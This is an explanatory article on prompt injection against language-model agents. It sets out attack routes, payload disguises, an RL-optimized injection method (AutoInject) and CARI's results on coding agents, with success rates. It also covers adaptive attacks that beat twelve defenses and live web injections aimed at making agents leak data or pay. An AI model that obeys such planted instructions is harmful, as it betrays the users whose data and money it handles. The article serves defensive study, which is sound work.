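# Prompt injection against applications built on language models: attack types, separate planners as a trust boundary, and what small test sweeps can show

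## What is prompt injection?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. An attacker supplies text that the model follows as an instruction, which makes the application do something its developer or user didn't want. The attacker may type the text straight into a chatbot (direct injection) or plant it in a web page, document or email that the application later reads while working for someone else (indirect injection). Indirect injection has drawn most of the attention since companies began letting these applications send mail, spend money and run code.

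In August, the nonprofit OWASP (2026), which publishes lists of common software weaknesses, issued a new edition of its top ten risks for language-model applications. Prompt injection ranked first for the third year running, despite relatively few recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OpenAI, whose own products face the attack, wrote in a blog post that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025).

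### One sequence of tokens

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It writes a reply by repeating this step. An application wraps ordinary code around that process. The developer writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions about the job and the tone, and the user adds a request. The application may then fetch relevant material, such as search results or stored documents. It may also offer the model tools, which are functions that the surrounding code can run. When the model writes a tool call, the code carries it out and appends the result to the text, and the model continues from there. People usually call an application that loops this way an agent.

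All of this reaches the model as one sequence. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) traces many of the weaknesses of these applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a model only predicts the next token, with no internal distinction between data and instructions. Developers put markers between the parts of a prompt, but the markers are tokens too. A model tends to follow them because of its training, and no code enforces this.

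David C defines prompt injection by the developer's mistake of combining their own instructions with untrusted content in a single prompt, then treating the reply as if a firm boundary had separated the two. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* uses a narrower definition, counting only cases where a third party, neither the user nor the AI, misleads the model. That excludes a user who types an attack into somebody else's application. NIST counts attacks by both users and third parties.

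Willison (2024), a software developer who has written about prompt injection since its beginning, complained that people keep confusing it with jailbreaking. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get a model to produce output that its maker trained it to refuse, and no application is necessary. By Willison's test, as quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, an attack is prompt injection only if somebody has joined trusted and untrusted text. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where a candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview. Recommending a candidate is not forbidden, so training the model to refuse harmful requests would not obviously help. The recommendation is harmful only because the candidate asked for it. The two attacks can also combine, since planted text may use a jailbreak technique.

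Language models also make errors without an attacker. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) lists several early cases in which Microsoft's Bing Chat produced unsettling replies soon after its launch, and search chatbots got facts wrong and cited one another's misinformation, all without adversarial prompting. When an assistant summarizes an email and gets a date wrong, the cause may be an ordinary error or an instruction from the sender to give the wrong date. Only the second is prompt injection, and a user who sees only the summary cannot tell which has happened. To distinguish them, testers choose the attacker's goal in advance and check for that specific result.

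### How the attack got its name

In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted experiments with GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model. The prompt asked for a translation into French, but the sentence to translate contained an instruction to write something else. GPT-3 followed that instruction, even when the prompt warned at length that the text might contain tricks. A day later Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, argued that this was a security exploit and proposed the name "prompt injection". A Twitter user had suggested the phrase that May, but Willison's post spread it.

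Within the week, strangers were attacking a Twitter bot that a recruitment startup had released to answer any mention of remote work using GPT-3. They got it to repeat its own instructions and make threats. By then Willison's tone had changed. In *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) wrote that he knew how to prevent older kinds of injection but had no idea how to prevent this one reliably.

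Perez and Ribeiro (2022) published the first systematic work on prompt injection, *Ignore Previous Prompt*, in November. They built a framework for composing attacks on GPT-3 and studied attacks with two aims. Goal hijacking replaces the application's task with the attacker's, and prompt leaking extracts the application's hidden instructions. Simple handwritten inputs were enough for both, so an attacker needed very little skill.

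All of these attackers typed into the application themselves. In February 2023, Greshake and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker instead places instructions where an application is likely to retrieve them. They demonstrated it against Bing's GPT-4 chat, code-completion engines, and test applications of their own. Bing Chat had a sidebar in the Edge browser that could read the page a user had open, and instructions on that page worked even when they were invisible to the user. Indirect injection also changes who is harmed. NIST notes that the victim is often the application's own user, who may only have asked for a summary.

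### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack from the late 1990s. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A poorly written web application builds its query by joining a fixed opening to whatever the visitor typed into the name field. If the visitor types characters that close the name and start a new command, the database runs that command. The visitor may then be able to read or delete every record.

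Parameterized queries prevent SQL injection. The developer sends the database a query with a placeholder, such as `select * from users where username = ?`, and sends the visitor's input separately. The query's structure is already fixed when the input arrives, so the database only compares the input with usernames, even if the visitor typed a command.

Willison hoped for parameterized prompts, with one field for instructions and others for data that the model would treat differently. A reader pointed out that one of OpenAI's models already had separate "instruction" and "input" fields, and that injections in the input still worked. Goodside tried putting the untrusted text in quotation marks inside a fixed format, but somebody broke that by writing input that imitated the format. In April 2023 Willison noted that parameterized prompts looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the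 language model architecture of the time.

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that a database can separate code from data because SQL has formal rules and a parser that applies them. Natural language has no such rules. "Send the report to Anna" is an instruction when the user writes it, but data when it appears in an email the user wants summarized. A developer can't simply tell the model to ignore every instruction it finds in a document, because users reasonably ask for things like "do what my manager asks in this message".

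There is some disagreement about whether comparing prompt injection to SQL injection helps or misleads developers. Narisetty and colleagues group the two with buffer overflows and cross-site scripting, because in all of them an attacker's data ends up where the machine expects control information. They point out that better recognition of malicious input never solved SQL injection, but a structural change did. David C calls the comparison dangerous because developers who accept it will expect a fix that may never come. He prefers to describe the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program that someone with fewer privileges can manipulate into misusing its own. Their positions are close in practice, since both hold that the model cannot enforce the separation between instructions and data, and both want ordinary deterministic code to limit what the application can do.

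### An email assistant, and who attacks it

Suppose an email assistant has tools to read the user's mail, look up an account number in the user's records, fetch web pages, and send mail. The user asks it to summarize a message from an outside sender about an unpaid invoice. In the message, the sender has planted an instruction to find the account number and mail it to an address the sender controls.

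The attack, if it works, runs as follows:

1. The application gives the model the system prompt, the descriptions of the tools and the user's request.
2. The model calls the tool that reads mail. The code returns the message, and the planted instruction is now part of the sequence.
3. The model follows the instruction and calls the account lookup. The number joins the sequence as well.
4. The model calls the tool that sends mail, with the attacker's address as recipient and the number in the body.
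5. The model writes a perfectly good summary of the invoice message, and the user notices nothing.

Every tool did what its programmer built it to do. The fault lies in who got to choose the calls.

A similar attack has worked on a real product, ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an email that outside researchers used against it in 2025. The email read like a routine follow-up about a company restructuring, told the assistant that it had full authorization, and directed it to submit an employee's name and address to a supposed compliance system. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time with one particular user request, which asked the assistant to search the day's mail for material on new employees. OpenAI concludes that the most effective attacks now resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people, more than crude commands to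 ignore earlier text. It also says that an attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that does damage in the wrong context. In the email assistant, the message is the source and sending mail is an obvious sink. Fetching web pages is a less obvious sink, because a web address can carry an account number to whoever runs the site.

How well a defense works depends on what one assumes about the attacker. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that many disputes about defenses are really disputes about these assumptions, and they set out the ones they regard as standard. The attacker controls the content of at least one untrusted channel, here the text of one email, but not the model's weights or the code that enforces security. The system prompt and the user's request count as trusted, while retrieved documents, web pages, tool results and incoming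 mail do not. Trusting the user's request is a simplification, since users sometimes paste in text from elsewhere. Greshake and colleagues mention an exploit in which a website added an instruction to text that a visitor copied and then pasted into ChatGPT.

Attackers also differ in what they know. NIST describes a range from full knowledge of the model, including its weights, to almost none. Narisetty and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the application's design, including its defenses, and can revise the attack until it works. This assumption is plausible because anyone can sign up for a commercial email assistant and test attacks on their own inbox.

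Prompt injection can compromise confidentiality, the integrity of actions, and the correctness of the text the user reads. Confidentiality is lost when the assistant sends out the account number. Integrity of actions means that the assistant sends only the mail its user wants sent, even when the mail contains no secret. The planted instruction could also make the text incorrect without requesting a tool call, for example by having the summary state that the user has already approved the invoice. Narisetty and colleagues concentrate on actions because they consider harmful text a content problem and harmful actions an authorization problem. This distinction is less clear when a person pays an invoice because of a false summary. NIST adds availability, since planted text can also make an application slow or useless to its owner.

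### Attack success rate, utility and AgentDojo

Nearly every test of these systems measures attack success rate and utility. The attack success rate is the share of attack cases in which the attacker achieves the goal. Utility is the share of the user's own tasks that the application completes, and researchers measure it both with and without an attack. Neither number means much alone. An email assistant that refuses to open any mail has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. A weak model can also have a low attack success rate because it tries to follow the planted instruction but fails.

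Both definitions draw heavily on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the benchmark that most later work uses. The benchmark simulates four settings: an office workspace with mail and calendar, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. It contains 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, and pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting.

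| Setting | User tasks | Attacker goals | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

Each user task and attacker goal has a check, written in ordinary code, that inspects the simulated setting after the run, for instance to see whether a given email was sent. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge because a good injection might hijack the judge too. A case counts toward utility under attack only if the agent solves the user's task and the attack leaves no side effects. The benchmark has grown since 2024, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts it at over 900 combinations, so two papers that report AgentDojo scores may have run different cases. The benchmark is still widely used. For example,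 *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 models from six providers in the same four settings.

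## What are the main categories of attack?

It is clearer to classify prompt injection attacks on four separate axes than in a single list of types. The axes are how the text reached the model, how the attacker wrote it, what the attacker wanted, and how long the effect lasted. Indirect injection, obfuscated injection, data theft and memory poisoning each describe one of these axes, in that order, so a single attack can be all four. For example, an assistant might read encoded text on a web page and save it to long-term memory, then follow it a week later and send out the user's files. The table uses the four axes to describe the email-assistant attack, in which an outside sender plants an instruction to mail out an account number.

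| Axis | Categories | Email-assistant attack |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | User's message, web page, email or document, tool result, tool description, skill file, stored memory, another agent, image | Email |
| Payload | Plain command, disguise as a required step or as authority, obfuscation, splitting across sources, text found by automated search | Plain command |
| Goal | Reveal hidden instructions, leak data, cause unwanted tool calls, corrupt the answer, stop the work | Leak data |
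| Duration | One reply, persistent | One reply |

These categories allow 9 × 5 × 5 × 2 = 450 combinations, although some make little sense. A developer who tests only differently worded emails covers very few of the combinations.

An attacker can get past different precautions by changing the email attack on one axis at a time. If the attacker moves the instruction to a company website, which the assistant opens to check who sent the invoice, a filter on incoming mail doesn't catch it. If the attacker keeps the email but explains that the accounts department needs the number before it can cancel a late fee, a filter for crude commands doesn't catch it. If the goal is a summary stating that the user has approved the invoice, blocking outgoing mail doesn't help. And if the instruction is to remember the sender as the user's accountant, that false memory remains after the user deletes the email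 and can still cause harm later.

### Delivery

Injection through the user's message is direct, and injection through any other route is indirect. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 37 attack papers collected up to October 2025, 17 on direct injection and 20 on indirect injection. Most of the work on agents concerned indirect injection. The paper also describes a supply-chain route, in which the attacker poisons a retrieval database or a model's training data.

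Email is a convenient route because the attacker needs only the target's email address. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, points out that the user may not have to ask the assistant for anything. For example, an assistant that sorts mail overnight would read the planted text without being asked.

Attackers can also place instructions in tool descriptions and skill files. A tool description explains when the model should use a tool, and a skill file is an add-on package of instructions for doing a particular job. The model is meant to follow both, so a developer can't handle them with a rule that outside text is only data. If an outside supplier writes a tool's description, that supplier's words enter every session in which the tool is available. The security company Adversa AI lists a walkthrough of such an attack on a finance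 agent built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio, using a poisoned description of a tool connected through MCP, a common standard for linking agents to tools. Other researchers have attacked coding agents by using a tool's description to get the agent to select the tool, then using the tool's result to supply further instructions.

An attacker can also hide text in an image so that the model can read it but a person can't see it. Wang and colleagues found three papers on this. Injected instructions can also arrive in messages from other agents, since one agent's output often becomes the next one's input.

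The categories overlap a little. Most agents fetch web pages and emails with tools, so these could also count as tool results. The term "tool result" is more useful if it covers only text that an outside service writes in response to the agent's call, such as an error message, because whoever controls that service can adapt the text to what the agent has just done.

### The same text by three routes

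*CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the route an injection takes matters when its wording stays the same, using coding agents, which edit and run software for a developer. On a large project, one team may run a server while another team's agent works on a program that uses it. The server's team decides what error messages the server returns but has no right to touch the other team's files or passwords. In a CARI attack, someone who controls the server puts instructions in those error messages. Fu and colleagues call this "direct" because a live component sends the text straight to the agent. By the usual definition it is indirect injection, since the text comes from a service that the agent consults.

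In one study, researchers built a small to-do-list application in four programming languages and asked the agent to repair a failing test. The server's reply contained an instruction presented as advice on fixing the fault. The ten attacker goals included collecting network details, sending out a fake login key, installing a chosen package and deleting the agent's history. A run counted as a success only if the agent completed the action. Across five models, with 15 runs for each combination of model, language and goal, the attack succeeded in 2,845 of 3,000 runs (94.8%). The success rate was lowest on GPT-5.4-mini, at 86.3%, and was 99.0% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The programming language made almost no difference to the success rate.

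For three of the goals, Fu and colleagues then placed the same text in a help document, a log file or the server's reply. They told the agent to look at that material each time, so the model always saw the text. Each figure below comes from 45 runs.

| Where the text appeared | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Help document | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| Log file | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| Server's reply to the agent's request | 93.3% | 97.8% |

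An agent repairing a fault has to act on error messages, which probably explains much of the difference. The text also read like repair advice, so it may have suited an error message better than a help document. An attacker who tailored the text to the document might do better than 9%.

The overall rate of 94.8% is unlikely to carry over to ordinary software projects. The application was tiny, nobody had to approve the agent's actions, and the models were smaller or older than today's best. Fu and colleagues don't claim that production systems would show the same rates. These limitations affect the comparison between routes less, because only the route varied.

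### Payload

The simplest payload is a plain command. A more careful attacker gives the model a reason to comply by presenting the action as a required step or by claiming authority. The email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025 did both by citing a supposed compliance system and claiming full authorization.

Fu and colleagues tested how wording affected their attacks on two commercial products. On average, the attacks succeeded 61.3% of the time against OpenAI's Codex and 58.7% against Anthropic's Claude Code. For three of the ten goals, however, the success rate was at most 13%. The texts for those three goals named specific commands, file paths or permissions. When the researchers rewrote them in vaguer diagnostic language, without changing the route or the goal, the success rates rose to between 33% and 73%. At least some of the products' resistance therefore depended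 on the wording of the request rather than the action it asked for.

Obfuscation means disguising the text itself. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam advertisement whose page hid the same kind of instruction in many ways. Some were meant to hide it from people, such as white text on a white background, which a model reads like any other text. Others were meant to get it past filters, including look-alike letters from other alphabets, invisible characters and encoded text. The page's creator also split a command between several page elements, so that a filter checking each element separately would find nothing wrong. An attacker could split an instruction between two emails in the same way if the assistant reads both.

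Wang and colleagues divide payloads by how the attacker produces them. Heuristic payloads come from a person's judgment or a fixed set of rules, while optimized payloads come from a program that tries many versions and keeps improving them.

| Type | How the attacker produces the text | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristic | By hand, from a template | 16 |
| Heuristic | With a language model that follows set rules | 3 |
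| Heuristic | By encoding it or hiding it in a file's structure | 4 |
| Optimized | With gradients, which require access to the model's weights | 6 |
| Optimized | With evolutionary or sampling methods, which need only the model's responses | 8 |

That makes 23 heuristic papers and 14 optimized ones. The template group also includes attacks through stored memory and poisoned training data, which are delivery routes, so the division isn't based purely on payloads. Wang and colleagues warn, based on these counts, that researchers still test most defenses against handwritten templates, so a defense may look strong because nobody has tried an optimized attack on it.

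### Learning to write an injection

*Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) presents an attack optimized with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its attempts. The program, AutoInject, uses a small language model to write a suffix, which is text that follows a fixed instruction from the attacker. It then runs the target agent on an AgentDojo case and checks whether the attack achieved the attacker's goal. AutoInject does not need the target's weights.

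The main difficulty is that an AgentDojo attack succeeds only if the agent makes the right tool call with the right details, such as the recipient's address. Almost every random suffix fails, and a long series of zeros gives the program nothing to learn from. AutoInject therefore asks another model, GPT-4o-mini, to compare each new suffix with the best one so far. The resulting estimate of the chance that the new suffix is better becomes part of the reward:

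`R = α·r_sec + β·r_util + γ·r_pref`

Here `r_sec` records whether the attacker's goal succeeded, `r_util` whether the agent also completed the user's task, and `r_pref` is the comparison score. The weights α, β and γ set how much each one counts. The program writes a group of suffixes at a time and scores suffix *i* against the others:

`A_i = (R_i − group mean) / group standard deviation`

Training then makes suffixes like the above-average ones more likely. Without a comparison score, a group in which every suffix failed would have equal rewards, and the program would learn nothing from it.

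| Target model | Best handwritten template | AutoInject |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 20.5% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 1.6% | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (banking tasks only) | 5.7% | 12.6% |

The comparison favors AutoInject, because a template is one fixed text while AutoInject can make up to 260 attempts at each case. To measure how much the learning contributed, Chen and colleagues removed both the training and the comparison score, leaving a model that wrote suffixes until one worked. On banking tasks, this model succeeded against GPT-4.1-nano in 90.5% of cases, nearly as often as the full method (97.7%). Against GPT-5-nano, the stronger target, it succeeded in 17.4% of cases, less than half the full method's rate of 36.6%.

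Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 98.5% of the users' tasks under attack, but only 75.0% without one. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the reward for completing the user's task. Repeated attempts may also help explain the difference, because AutoInject stops as soon as it finds a run in which both the attacker and the user succeed, so it tends to select the agent's good runs.

An attacker usually can't watch a stranger's agent and retry an attack 260 times, so Chen and colleagues prepared suffixes on GPT-5-nano and used them unchanged on other models. With one attacker goal and 16 banking tasks, the suffixes succeeded 45.0% of the time on GPT-4o-mini but only 1.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a separate test on eight cases from all four AgentDojo settings, they succeeded 55.8% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the agent then completed only 6.7% of the users' tasks, which a user would probably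 notice. Eight cases are too few to show much about why the results differ so widely.

Most of the models Chen and colleagues targeted were small or old. They also found that Claude Haiku 4.5 kept asking for clarification before acting, which the AgentDojo setup doesn't allow for. However, they got past a model trained to resist injection in about a fifth of a set of hard cases.

### Goal

Most research is about making an application do or write what the attacker wants. Wang and colleagues call this category integrity and put 30 of their 37 papers in it, with four under confidentiality and two under availability.

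Leaking data often requires a tool call, so one attack may seem to have two goals. The goal is whatever the attacker ultimately wants. In the email-assistant attack, the attacker uses the email only to obtain the account number, so the goal is a leak. If the attacker wanted the assistant to email insults to the user's boss, the unwanted tool call would itself be the goal.

Attackers often extract the system prompt so they can write a better attack, which is why Unit 42 rates this goal as critical. Unit 42 also found an attempt to corrupt the answer, in which a spa's website used hidden text to solicit favorable reviews from AI systems.

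One CARI attack was meant to stop the agent's work, or at least make it use far more tokens. The server sent the agent a message saying to expect failures and keep retrying until attempt 100. When the attack succeeded, average use rose from about 6,000 tokens to 12 million. The test environment had no limit on the number of steps, and an ordinary limit would have reduced token use considerably.

### Duration

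An attack is persistent if it still influences the application after the session that read the planted text has ended. A planted email that stays in the inbox doesn't by itself make an attack persistent, because the assistant has to open the email again. An attack that isn't persistent can still cause lasting harm. For example, if the assistant sends someone an account number, the disclosure can't be undone.

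An attack can last beyond a single session if the agent stores it in memory. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* covered an analysis of this by the security company Forcepoint. An agent reads hidden text on a web page, saves it as a fact, and relies on it weeks later in an unrelated task. The attack reaches the agent through the web page in the first session and through memory in later ones. By then the page may no longer exist, and neither the user nor an investigator can easily trace the bad result to its cause.

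An attack can also persist by moving from one agent to another. In an experiment by Fu and colleagues, an agent received an instruction from the compromised server, carried it out, and wrote a new test file containing a copy of the instruction. A fresh agent, with no shared history, ran the file and did the same. The chain continued for all five steps of the experiment with each of the three models they tried. Such a chain is therefore possible in a cooperative test environment, but five steps are little evidence of how far one would spread elsewhere.

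### Injections on live websites

Security companies have also searched the web for injections that other people have planted. They can count attempts this way, but they can rarely tell whether any agent followed the injected instructions.

Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that adds 2 to 3 billion pages a month, for common injection phrases. Its researchers used Gemini to judge the intent of each match and checked the results by hand. Most matches were harmless, often articles about prompt injection. The real injections included pranks, requests to add certain facts to AI summaries, attempts to promote a business, and attempts to keep AI systems away. One site sent AI readers to a page that never finished loading. A few injections were meant to steal data or delete files, but these looked like experiments by individual site owners.

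The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no count of the pages, so the increase could be from a very small base. The archive leaves out most social media, and a search for familiar phrases will miss unusual ones.

Unit 42 also found mostly simple attacks. It classified 85.2% of the persuasion and evasion techniques it detected as social engineering, and attackers most often placed the text in plain view (37.8%). By contrast, Wang and colleagues found that 27 of 37 research papers dealt with hidden payloads. Researchers may be ahead of attackers, though simple injections are also the easiest to find. In Unit 42's data, the most common aim was to make an AI system produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by data destruction (14.2%), but a hidden instruction to delete a database has no effect unless the agent has access to one.

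A scam advertisement that Unit 42 first reported in December 2025 contained many hidden instructions meant to get it approved by an automated ad reviewer. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a deployed system.

Other sites try to make agents pay. In July 2026, Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* described a fake documentation page for a Python library, which its creator had pushed up the search results. Hidden text and metadata on the page present a $3 license, payable by card or cryptocurrency, as the way to fix a programming error. On the payload axis, this attack is disguised as a required step. The page offers the same fake license to human developers, so its owner could make money even if it fooled no agents.

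Zscaler tested its own agent on the page with 26 models, using no real money and setting no spending limit. The agent paid when running on four of them: two versions of Meta's Llama, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler calls its results evidence of "measurable real-world impact", but these payments happened only in its test environment. According to SC Media, the cryptocurrency wallet had received some money, but never the small sum the page requested. Zscaler's Amit Banker told SC Media that the low price may be deliberate, because a payment of a few dollars is unlikely to set off a fraud alert or exceed an agent's spending limit.

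Zscaler linked the page to ten code repositories under one account, each connected to a similar site. Unit 42's March report had already described one of these sites, a supposed running blog that tried to make agents buy shoes. The operation therefore seems to have lasted at least four months. Neither company reports an agent that lost its user's money.

A separate site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden text meant to persuade models that it was the official address. The attacker's goal here is to corrupt the model's answer. When Zscaler also supplied the real DeBank site, none of the 26 models accepted the fake. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 was wrong in one setup and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in another.

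### Demonstrations from July 2026

Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, grouped four other attacks disclosed that July as examples of a single flaw, but at least one is not prompt injection. Manifold Security showed that any extension in a user's browser could forge a click on Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, and so start one of nine built-in tasks, including reading the user's Gmail. The attacker supplies no text for the model to follow. Claude for Chrome's ordinary code fails to check that the click is real, and a programmer can add that check. According to Adversa AI, the other three attacks involved ChatGPT's connectors to outside services, memory poisoning and browser extensions.

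A University of Washington study used prompt injection against seven browsers with built-in agents. In four of them, text on one page could make the agent read data from another site, according to Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026). Since 1995, browsers have used a rule called the same-origin policy to prevent websites from reading each other's data. An agent can get around the rule because it works across sites on the user's behalf. The tests ran in late January and early February, months before the press coverage, so the browsers may have changed since.

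The newsletter openmatter describes a demonstration by AI Now in which the planted text sits in a folder of code. When a developer asks Claude Code or Codex to review the folder in autonomous mode, the agent runs the attacker's program on the developer's computer without asking for approval. The same text worked on Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, all newer than those companies' models in the CARI experiments. AI Now cites this result to argue that no model update will fix the problem. Nobody had seen the attack in use.

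## Why is the model that writes the answer a weak boundary?

The model that writes the answer receives instructions and data through one channel, and only its training separates them. This is one reason to believe AI Now's claim that no model update will fix prompt injection. Developers still often treat this model, the application's generation layer, as a trust boundary. They put the rules in the system prompt and expect the model to follow them, whatever instructions a user's message or an email contains.

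### The one-channel argument

The argument is easier to check in symbols. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, write an agent's input at step *t* as

`H_t = (s, t_u, a_1 … a_(t−1), o_1 … o_(t−1))`

Here `s` is the system prompt, `t_u` is the user's task, the `a` terms are the model's earlier actions, and the `o` terms are whatever its tools have returned. The model draws its next action from a probability distribution, `π`, that depends on all of this:

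`a_t ~ π(· | H_t)`

In the email assistant, the message about the unpaid invoice is one of the `o` terms. Changing its wording can change the probability of every possible next action, including a call that mails out the account number. The formula does not limit the message's influence to the words of the summary.

Labeling the parts as system, user or tool messages doesn't change this. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) cites research suggesting that models infer where text came from more by how it sounds than by its label. If so, an attacker can give text the authority of a system prompt by imitating its tone.

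The argument shows that the architecture doesn't rule out a successful injection, but it doesn't show how often one will succeed. Training could still make the bad tool call extremely unlikely for nearly every text an attacker would think to write.

An email summarizer's output has to depend on untrusted text, because a summary that ignored the email would be useless. The email should affect the wording of the summary but not the choice of tool. When one model both writes the summary and chooses the tool, the developer has no place inside the model to enforce that difference.

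A small chance of failure doesn't disqualify a security measure. Somebody could in principle guess an encryption key, but the search would take more computation than anyone has. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) contrast this difficulty with a defense that an attacker can beat by running a cluster of ordinary chips for a day. Nobody has calculated a comparable minimum effort for overcoming a model's learned tendencies, so researchers can only attack the model and see how long it resists.

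### Prompting, training and detectors

In-band defenses work on the model or its text. Prompting, the easiest kind to apply, changes the text around the untrusted material. Some early developers added a setting to the system prompt, such as one that turned web browsing off, and attackers responded with the opposite setting. Later, more careful versions include Spotlighting, which marks or transforms retrieved text to show where it came from, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after that text.

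With both in place, the email assistant's code would fetch the invoice message and wrap it in markers. The system prompt would identify anything between the markers as material to summarize. After the closing marker, the code would repeat the user's request, so that the last instruction the model reads comes from the user. This takes a few lines of code and works with any model. But the markers and the reminder help only if the model gives them more weight than the attacker's text.

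Training changes the model's weights. One approach is the instruction hierarchy, which ranks the system prompt above the user and the user above anything that a tool returns. Developers train the model on examples in which these sources conflict and reward it for obeying the higher one. StruQ uses reserved tokens to mark where instructions end and data begins, and trains the model to respect that boundary. SecAlign, like its successor MetaSecAlign, trains the model to prefer one response over another. In outline, this kind of training works as follows:

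1. Researchers take ordinary tasks that come with some data, and insert commands into the data.
2. They pair a response that completes the user's task with one that obeys the inserted command.
3. They adjust the weights to make the first response more probable and the second less so.

The model then tends to ignore commands in data, at least when they resemble the ones in its training examples.

A detector is a separate program that inspects text and blocks whatever looks like an injection. Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small language models trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. A developer can add one without changing the main model.

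Some detectors instead depend on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel gives a model a secret key and tells it to repeat the key while ignoring the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has probably hijacked it. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a request to summarize what the tools returned. If a tool call appears in both runs, it probably came from the tool results and not from the user, so MELON flags an injection. Nasr and colleagues treat these two detectors as a separate class.

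He and colleagues think all of these defenses share a weakness. Each one responds to features of the untrusted text, such as its commands, its formatting or the behavior it causes, and none checks whether the next action follows from what the user asked for. The attacker controls the text and can rewrite it until those features disappear, while keeping the same goal. In one of their examples, a search program got a command past a filter by rewording it, without an imperative verb, as a remark about what a morning meeting had agreed.

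### Twelve defenses under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defenses, ten against prompt injection and two (RPO and Circuit Breakers) against jailbreaks. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of these defenses, but researchers now usually test defenses with fixed collections of old attacks, or with general-purpose attack programs given little computing power. Nasr and colleagues instead used adaptive attacks, which they revised to target each defense, and set no tight limit on computing power.

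The researchers attacked the defenses with four methods. The gradient method uses the model's weights to estimate which changes to a text would help the attack, though they found it unreliable for language. The reinforcement learning method works much like AutoInject. The search method keeps the most successful texts and has a language model write variations on them. The fourth was an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defenses by hand.

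The table gives the results of the automated attacks.

| Defense | Kind | Method | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompting | Search | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | Search | Above 95% |
| RPO (jailbreaks) | Prompting | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| StruQ | Training | Reinforcement learning | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | Search | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers (jailbreaks) | Training | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
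| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detector | Search | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Detector | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Detector with a secret | Reinforcement learning | Every case tested |
| MELON | Detector with a secret | Search | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defense |

With AgentDojo's own fixed attacks, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had allowed success rates as low as 1%, and MetaSecAlign had reported 2%.

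The defenses can't be ranked by these figures. Nasr and colleagues followed each original paper's own test, so success means different things in different rows. Against StruQ, the attacker only had to make the model print a certain phrase, while against MetaSecAlign the attacker had to make the agent carry out an unwanted action in AgentDojo. Nasr and colleagues also picked whichever method seemed most likely to work on each defense, so PIGuard's 71% may reflect a better detector or a less suitable attack.

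Against StruQ and similar training, the attacking program succeeded mostly by imitating a system prompt, as one would expect if models treat text as authoritative because of its tone. Many of the texts that got past the detectors read like routine office policy and contained nothing obviously hostile. A detector that blocked such text would also block a lot of genuine mail, unless it had information about what the user had asked for.

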